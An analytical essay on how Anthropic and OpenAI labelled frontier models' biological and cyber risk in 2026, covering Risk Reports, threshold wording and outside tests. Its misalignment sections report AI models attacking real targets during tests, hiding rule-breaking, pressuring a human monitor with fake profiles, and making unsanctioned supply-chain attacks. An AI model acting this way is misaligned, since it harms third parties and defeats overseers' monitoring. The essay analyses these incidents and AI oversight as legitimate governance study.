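A precautionary label is a reasonable step for a company that cannot rule out a capability, but it does little to persuade anyone else. A government has less reason to act on that uncertainty than on a finding that the model has the capability. Anthropic also had practical reasons for the change. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards that the highest levels called for.

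Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to decide which safety level each model needed for each threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead has four thresholds with no numbered levels attached:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons;
- significant help for more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, in making new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19;
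- opportunities for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets;
- automation or dramatic acceleration of research in key fields, including AI itself.

Anthropic still has to address whether its models have crossed these thresholds. For each threshold, it describes its own plans and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendation for the industry is mainly to make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic dropped lists of required controls for future levels because it had found them too rigid.

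Anthropic still uses the term "ASL-3" for safeguards that already exist. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, classifies Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as capable enough to require ASL-3 protections, but not the smaller Haiku 4.5. The label therefore still roughly indicates capability, but there is no longer an ASL-4 tier for stronger models.

Risk Reports are the main replacement for levels. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, the report describes what the models can do and which safeguards are in place, then rates the risk in words, such as "very low". Like xAI's "low risk" rating for Grok 4, these ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards, so they can stay the same when a model becomes more capable, as long as its safeguards improve too.

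Whether a model has crossed a threshold also matters less than it did. Anthropic writes in the Mythos Preview system card that it may go into less detail on that question if the safeguards keep the risk low either way.

### What the new policy gained and lost

The most detailed outside assessment of the new policy is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They think this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic had also committed to protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, but now only recommends this for the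 industry. It still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

They became more positive on a closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, because the old policy made an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards. If the company had left its promise to pause in place and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. They prefer that it be open about what it will not do. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

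One argument for the change is that a company can more easily give an honest written verdict when the verdict has no automatic consequences. Under the old policy, a company that declared it had crossed a higher threshold would have had to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave it an incentive not to declare it. The drawback of the new approach is that outsiders can't tell from the verdict what the company would do if the verdict were worse.

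Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy without explanation. The old policy had listed cyber operations only as an ability under assessment, with no formal threshold. Williams and Freund suggested that the company might now think cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the same day Anthropic first gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview.

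### Strong evidence in cybersecurity

With little human guidance, Mythos Preview found zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it also turned them into working attacks. Anthropic considered this a step change from its earlier models, and the test results support that description.

Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 hacking puzzles Anthropic used from Cybench, a public benchmark, in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a short description, it scored 83 percent, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.6.

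Another test used bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had exploited such bugs only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, although nearly all of its successes depended on the same two bugs. When Anthropic reran the test without those two, Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6. In all, it used four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. But the test left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so a successful exploit would not have been enough to take over a real user's machine.

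Outside testers tried the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their ranges. It solved a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic does not name the testers, but the result matches one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute wrote in December 2026 that in April Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network.

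The testers concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks on its own if their security was weak. The test ranges had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview failed on another range that simulated industrial control systems. It found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. These results probably understate its ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

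This evidence is more direct than anything behind the biology labels of 2025. A biology tester has to guess how a good written plan would translate into laboratory work, but a model that finds an unknown flaw in a real browser and writes code to exploit it has already done much of what an attacker would want.

### A decision outside the policy

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic makes explicit that the decision against general release "does not stem from" the requirements of its policy. The company chose it separately. Version 2.2 would not have required it either, since it had no cyber threshold. The current policy did call for a published account of how a much more capable model changed the analysis in the February Risk Report, and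 Anthropic's verdicts barely moved:

| Threat | February 2026, mainly Opus 4.6 | April 2026, Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
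| Automated research | Very low | Threshold not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| Cyberattacks | No verdict | No verdict |

Someone who read only these verdicts would not have guessed that Anthropic was withholding the model from the public. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold like OpenAI's High and Critical levels, so outsiders had no written rule for how capable the next model would have to be before the company withheld it too.

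Anthropic described the safeguards it expected a public model with similar skills to need. It planned to block work that is almost always harmful, such as writing computer worms. In most cases, it also planned to block risky work that defenders sometimes need, such as developing exploits. For the Glasswing partners, it monitored these uses but blocked none of them, so restricted access was the main protection.

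Later releases followed this approach. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had introduced one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and in September it did the same with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explains in the card for the September pair that the two share identical weights, so their names mark a difference in safeguards rather than underlying capability. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks some high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users.

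Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still had no threshold for cyberattacks.

### Biology and AI research, where thresholds exist

Anthropic did have thresholds for biology, but the evidence there was less clear. The policy's threshold for known weapons, now called CB-1, has almost the same wording as the old CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-3. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed this threshold, and applied safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3.

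| Test | Result Anthropic considers notable | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus acquisition, task 1 | Above 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Virus acquisition, task 2 | Above 80% | 91% | 94% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% or more | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| Critical failures in a written virus protocol, out of 18 | Fewer than 1.8 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Opus 4 scored 83 percent on the first virus acquisition task in May 2025, slightly more than Mythos Preview did almost a year later. Anthropic may have changed the scoring between the two tests, but the task evidently barely distinguishes recent models from one another.

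In the protocol trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors than the ten who used Opus 4.6, but none of them produced a complete protocol. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, also fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. However, the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day to finish, and with so few people a difference of one error may well be due to chance.

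Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model provided specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. Two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4, the rating for insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert.

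By September Anthropic was more definite than it had been with Opus 4, when it went no further than "not yet determined". It wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities, although it was somewhat uncertain about its judgements on chemical and biological risk. It announced no new level and kept the biological safeguards it already had on Fable 5.

The threshold for new weapons, CB-2, caused a different problem. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of it because experts found the model weak at original ideas and prone to overcomplicated plans. But the company admitted that on a "very literal reading" the model, like many others, already gave "significant help" to the groups described in the threshold, simply by making people more productive. Anthropic said in April that it would probably revise the text, and it did so in May. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can stand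 in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is clearer, but the threshold as written is also more demanding, so a finding of "below CB-2" in September is not equivalent to the same finding in April.

Anthropic no longer had useful tests for automated research. Mythos Preview passed the bar for top human performance on all the tasks the company had once used to show that its models were far from the threshold. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's experience and its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement. Employees estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but the threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and doubling it takes a fortyfold gain,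 then a fourfold gain raises it by only about 30 percent.

That conclusion depends on an estimate that outsiders can't check. Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities had risen faster than before, and the company attributed the faster rise to advances by human researchers, whom it had interviewed. It called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able to share.

### From "very low" to "low"

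A verdict in words can also change when the models stay the same, as Anthropic's verdict on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals nobody intended) did in August 2026.

In April, Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", although early versions of Mythos Preview had sometimes broken rules to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, hidden what they had done. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the rating in the summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". It again rated the risk "very low" for Fable 5 on 24 July. Three weeks later, in its second Risk Report, it raised the rating to "low".

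Anthropic had learned in between that its models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, questioned the company about the incidents. According to a letter from his office, the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

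Another letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes a separate disclosure by the UK AI Security Institute in August. During one of the institute's tests, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it.

In the September card, Anthropic says it changed the rating to "low" because it was more uncertain after these disclosures. The first incident had already happened when Anthropic was still rating the risk "very low", so the company's knowledge changed in August more than the risk did.

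The discovery also weakened older evidence. In February, Anthropic had reported that it had detected no incident that might involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. A clean record of this kind is only as reassuring as the monitoring behind it. Suppose that a model misbehaves ten times. If monitoring catches each case with a probability of 90 percent, there is almost no chance that all ten go unnoticed. If it catches only 10 percent, the chance is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). (These figures are invented.)

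Anthropic's second Risk Report also gave a worse verdict on known chemical and biological weapons because of a fault in the company's safeguards. The models' abilities had not changed in this case either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and that the revised verdict was still no higher than "low".

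Outsiders have checked some of these verdicts. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. In October it published another, on Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

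METR thus accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. Reassurance based on the models' limited ability will weaken as they improve, unless better evidence about their behaviour replaces it. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

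## OpenAI's cybersecurity labels, from High to Critical, 2026

OpenAI had two written thresholds for cyberattack capability, High and Critical, while Anthropic had none when it withheld Mythos Preview. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In September, it stated that another model, Astra, had met the Critical threshold.

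A model can reach either level by meeting one of two conditions:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attacks | Automates operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets | Devises and carries out new strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |
| Software flaws | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human help |

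A hardened target is a system with strong protections. It takes judgement to decide how strong those protections must be and how many systems count as "many".

### A warning before the first label

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It had issued a similar notice for biology six months earlier, but this time it could cite a steep rise in a test score. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76 percent in November.

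OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main reason for the warning was the models' ability to work for long periods. An attacker could use such a model to keep trying until something worked. But he said such brute-force attacks are easier to defend against, and "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

Even after the notice, OpenAI judged that its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was below High because it did not operate consistently enough.

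### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states, in almost the same words as the company's 2025 biology cards, that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but was taking a precautionary approach because it could not rule this out. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nonetheless described the model as the first to hit the High category.

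OpenAI had a more specific basis for labeling GPT-5.3-Codex than it had for ChatGPT agent. It had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all of them.

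| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency, on flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Whole attacks on simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

Only the Cyber Range results show a clear improvement. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the three-percentage-point difference is about three more successes in 102 attempts. If CVE-Bench was the test on which GPT-5.2-Codex had proved too inconsistent, those three successes determined whether a model was labelled High.

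On the Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Half of the gain came from scenarios OpenAI had just added. In one of these, the model had to notice that a server was running altered software, work out how that software functioned and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them key details. GPT-5.3-Codex failed a scenario about evading detection, except on early attempts when it succeeded through a loophole that OpenAI then closed.

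Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a smaller change. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86 percent of its network attack challenges on average, compared with 68 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. But GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not labelled High in cybersecurity, solved all of them. It also scored 80 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 72 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular ran GPT-5.2 Thinking with its own agent software and GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's, which may account for some of the difference. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a harder test of long attacks with several stages.

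OpenAI called passing the canary thresholds on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the simulated networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack and fewer distractions than real networks. The label was therefore a precaution, but unlike ChatGPT agent's label, it had a stated trigger.

In March OpenAI extended the High label to a general-purpose model. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) again describes the company as "treating" the model as High. By August OpenAI had dropped this qualified wording and wrote that it had "assessed" GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold.

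### Whether "treated as High" carries the same duties

Within days of the February release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Nolan reports that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model has High cyber capability, to stop the model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

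OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so noncompliance remains an allegation.

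In the reply that Nolan reports, OpenAI did not claim to be exempt from the duties because it was only treating the model as High and had not found it to be High. OpenAI had also written in the system card that the precautionary label activated the safeguards associated with High, and it had prepared the internal Safeguards Report that its framework requires. Both sides therefore argued as though a precautionary label carried the same duties as an established one.

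The dispute was instead about autonomy, where OpenAI treated doubt differently. It had applied the High label for cyber capability because it could not rule High out, but it considered the extra safeguards for autonomy unnecessary because the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. Yet OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, much as it did for cyber capability. It had also written that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", although an improvement doesn't show that the model had enough autonomy to require the extra safeguards.

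If OpenAI had applied the rule-out convention to both questions, it would probably have needed the disputed safeguards. A "High in cybersecurity" label alone doesn't show which safeguards are running, because some of them depend on a second judgement that isn't part of the label.

### Equal scores, unequal labels

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies on the same simulated networks. Its spring 2026 results showed that readers can learn little from a cyber label about the differences between companies. The main test, The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a small company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

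OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it was the second model to complete the attack, on a network with no active defences. It also did so in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on the institute's hardest capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6 percent, according to Digital Today.

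Anthropic had no cyber level to assign to Mythos Preview and did not release the model to the public. OpenAI kept its models at High until Astra and released them with safeguards. On this evidence, the companies treated the two models differently because their policies differed, not because the models differed in ability. A later version of Mythos Preview did outperform the OpenAI model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version also completed an industrial control simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before.

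The AI Security Institute's comparisons also cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Its *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held for the skills behind OpenAI's February label, open models would have had them between June and September. The institute cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

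All these comparisons go out of date quickly. In February, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model can complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would nearly triple in the seven months between OpenAI's first High label and its first Critical one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

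### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI was already tightening its security when it tested Astra. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that agents running a cyber test called ExploitGym had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training, along with other frontier training, for two weeks.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. Because the Critical label requires safeguards during development, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests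 that this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its model because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI used the words "cannot rule out" in both February and August. In February it applied the High label on that basis, but in August it put safeguards in place and waited for more evidence before applying the Critical label. The August decision was closer to Google DeepMind's approach to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for which it had put safeguards in place without announcing that the model had reached the level.

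Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) blurred this distinction by reporting that OpenAI had delayed Astra after it "reached critical hacking abilities". OpenAI first made that claim on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had already restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, under new security requirements.

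OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Under its framework, OpenAI can release a Critical model if the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and it judged that Astra's did. In December, Axios had instead described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

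OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned actions, meaning harmful steps no user asked for, whenever a customer's version of Astra uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that this takes significant computing power. These safeguards were of the general kind the Midas Project had found missing in February.

The evidence on how much Astra needs them is mixed. OpenAI built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But later in September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

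### The evidence behind the Critical label

Between the two announcements, OpenAI collected several kinds of evidence, including results from ExploitBench. Astra got a perfect score on this test, even at its lowest reasoning setting. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack, counting the best of five attempts.

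OpenAI did not fully trust this result because the flaws were public and Astra's training data might have described them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different published one. Astra got full credit for the task, even though it had relied partly on memory.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra turned them into working attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, using much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Twenty flaws in one program is a narrow sample, and both sets mainly test whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone else has found. The Critical threshold requires a model to find new ones, so the two unreported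 flaws are more relevant to the label than either score.

The tests led by OpenAI's own security experts came closest to the threshold. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. The targets were a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both in hardened configurations.

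- After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of new flaws that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
- In the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

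These results meet much of the threshold's wording, including zero-days, working attacks, hardened real-world systems and no human guidance. It is less clear whether two targets amount to "many" systems. Other tests add to the number. In one, OpenAI gave the models 22 targets modelled on components of its own systems. Nearly all the flaws were unknown to the software's makers. Astra broke into 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.

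Irregular tested the same two models on real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
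| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty, but Sol did slightly better on the "hard" ones than on the "easy" ones, so the sorting is only a rough guide. The overall gain is still large. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system, a browser and an up-to-date phone.

But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Its browser test, for example, ran with the sandbox switched off, so the attack Astra found would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's browser. OpenAI's threshold mentions hardened systems twice, so Irregular's results raise some doubt about whether Astra meets it. They don't refute OpenAI's finding, because one success shows that a model can do something, and OpenAI reports successes against a hardened browser and operating system. Effort may explain some of the difference,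 since OpenAI gave Astra 41 hours and dozens of helper agents for the browser alone. Even so, the strongest evidence that Astra can attack hardened systems came from OpenAI itself, which withheld the products' names while their makers fixed the flaws.

### The AI Security Institute's test in December

A stronger outside check came three months after the release, on 1 December, when the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that experts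 recommend to real companies.

The institute tested three OpenAI models:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber label | High | Critical | Critical |
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies with 95 percent confidence that its success rate under these conditions is at least 78 percent (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76 percent, excluding runs that did not finish. If Sol had failed all of ten runs (an invented number), its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Even then, the gap between Sol and the two Astra models would be far too wide to be explained by chance.

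The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, a way of working that the institute had not seen on its networks before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access, and so a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours, and an attacker would have had to gain the extra access some other way.

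Allowing for these limits, the institute said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results mostly concern the condition about whole attacks, for which OpenAI's published evidence was more limited. Zero Energy gave the models a goal but no prepared route, which matches the requirement to devise and carry out a strategy. How well it matches the "hardened targets" requirement depends on whether a network can count as hardened when nobody is defending it.

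GPT-6.2 Astra did the job in about a third of GPT-6 Astra's time and at well under half the cost, but both models are rated Critical. OpenAI has no higher level, so the label will not reflect further progress in cybersecurity.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports no runs by Claude or Gemini models, and mentions only that the institute expects to test other companies' models in the future. Other companies' labels therefore can't be compared with Zero Energy results, and the test can't show whether Astra performs better on it than Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which carries no cyber label.

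### Why Critical has firmer support than the labels of 2025

The most important difference from the biology labels is that OpenAI could wait for proof, because testers could let the model attack real software and see whether it got in, as with Mythos Preview. That makes a rule-in convention practical, and OpenAI used one on 1 September. It delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks, gathered evidence and then stated that the model met the threshold. None of the main biology labels of 2025 came with such a statement.

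The different labels on Sol (High) and Astra (Critical) also correspond to a measured difference in ability. The gap appears in tests by OpenAI, Irregular and the institute, which used different targets and methods. By contrast, in 2025 OpenAI labelled gpt-5-thinking High and left o3 below High, although SecureBio found the two almost equal in virology. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex had a clear lead over its unlabelled predecessors on OpenAI's Cyber Range but not on Irregular's tests.

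The institute's result is especially useful evidence because it could have embarrassed OpenAI. If Astra had failed on Zero Energy as Sol did, readers would have had good reason to suspect that its label was precautionary too. SecureBio was in a similar position with ChatGPT agent, and found that it was better at literature search but showed little improvement elsewhere.

The case is weakest on attacks against active defenders. Neither the institute's network nor OpenAI's expert-led tests included any, and in Irregular's results, evading detection was the only skill that hardly changed between Sol and Astra. The published tests of Astra don't show whether a defended environment would still catch such attacks easily, as Matin said in December 2025 about much weaker models.

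## Why companies label early, late or not at all

Measured ability explains fairly well why OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra Critical. It doesn't explain why OpenAI labelled gpt-5-thinking High in biology but not o3, or why xAI announced no level for a model that may have had the best virology score of summer 2025. Caution about severe harm, commercial and political incentives, the convention on burden of proof, or the readiness of safeguards could explain these differences. In the decision model from the first section, all four change a company's cut-off without changing its estimate of the danger.

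| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected wording | Expected revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about severe harm | Before proof, and earliest where the worst outcome is gravest | Open about doubt | The label stays until there is good evidence of safety, and older models that look as dangerous get it too |
| Incentives | Early if attention is useful, late if the label is expensive | Publicity omits the caveats, or mild words replace a label | Safeguards loosen after complaints, or when rivals don't follow |
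| Burden of proof | Rule-out: when tests stop being reassuring. Rule-in: after a demonstration | "Cannot rule out" or "meets" | The label changes when the evidence does |
| Readiness of safeguards | When the safeguards work, or on a schedule set in advance | Talk of preparation and practice | Later models get the label almost automatically |

### Caution and the burden of proof

Caution fits the wording of the 2025 labels. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 crossed its threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent. Caution could also explain why OpenAI applied its label for biology before the one for cybersecurity, since it warns that a Critical model in biology could lead to millions of deaths. But the models' hacking skills were still weak in mid-2025, which could explain the same order.

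Caution explains the labelling of older models less well. A company acting on caution alone would have labelled o3 retroactively after labelling gpt-5-thinking, which was about equally capable in biology, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have done so. The two models' safeguards differed less than the labels suggest, because o3 already had early versions of the new ones.

Caution and a rule-out convention predict the same decisions for Opus 4, since the convention makes caution a rule. The public record can't show whether Anthropic's leaders were worried about the model or were following their policy. The two explanations can be distinguished only when a company does more or less than its rules require. OpenAI's framework didn't require it to treat doubtful models as High, so the written rule can't explain the label on ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's policy didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview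 either. Some other motive, whether caution or self-interest, must have contributed to both decisions.

The burden of proof explains the Astra case best. OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in August 2026, and applied the Critical label in September after gathering more evidence. The biology labels have changed much less. OpenAI still called its label precautionary more than a year after first using it, and Anthropic seems never to have reported a final conclusion on Opus 4. This is unsurprising under a rule-out convention, because a company has to show that an ability is absent before it can remove a label, and that gets harder as models improve.

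### Whether the safeguards were ready

Companies' readiness to apply safeguards explains much of the timing of labels in 2025. Anthropic had decided in advance to use ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 and had tried out the new classifiers on an earlier model. OpenAI tested its safeguards on o3, applied the label to ChatGPT agent a few months later, and then gave "organizational readiness" as its main reason for labelling GPT-5. Its later flagship models have also had the label, as expected once safeguards exist and are easy to reuse.

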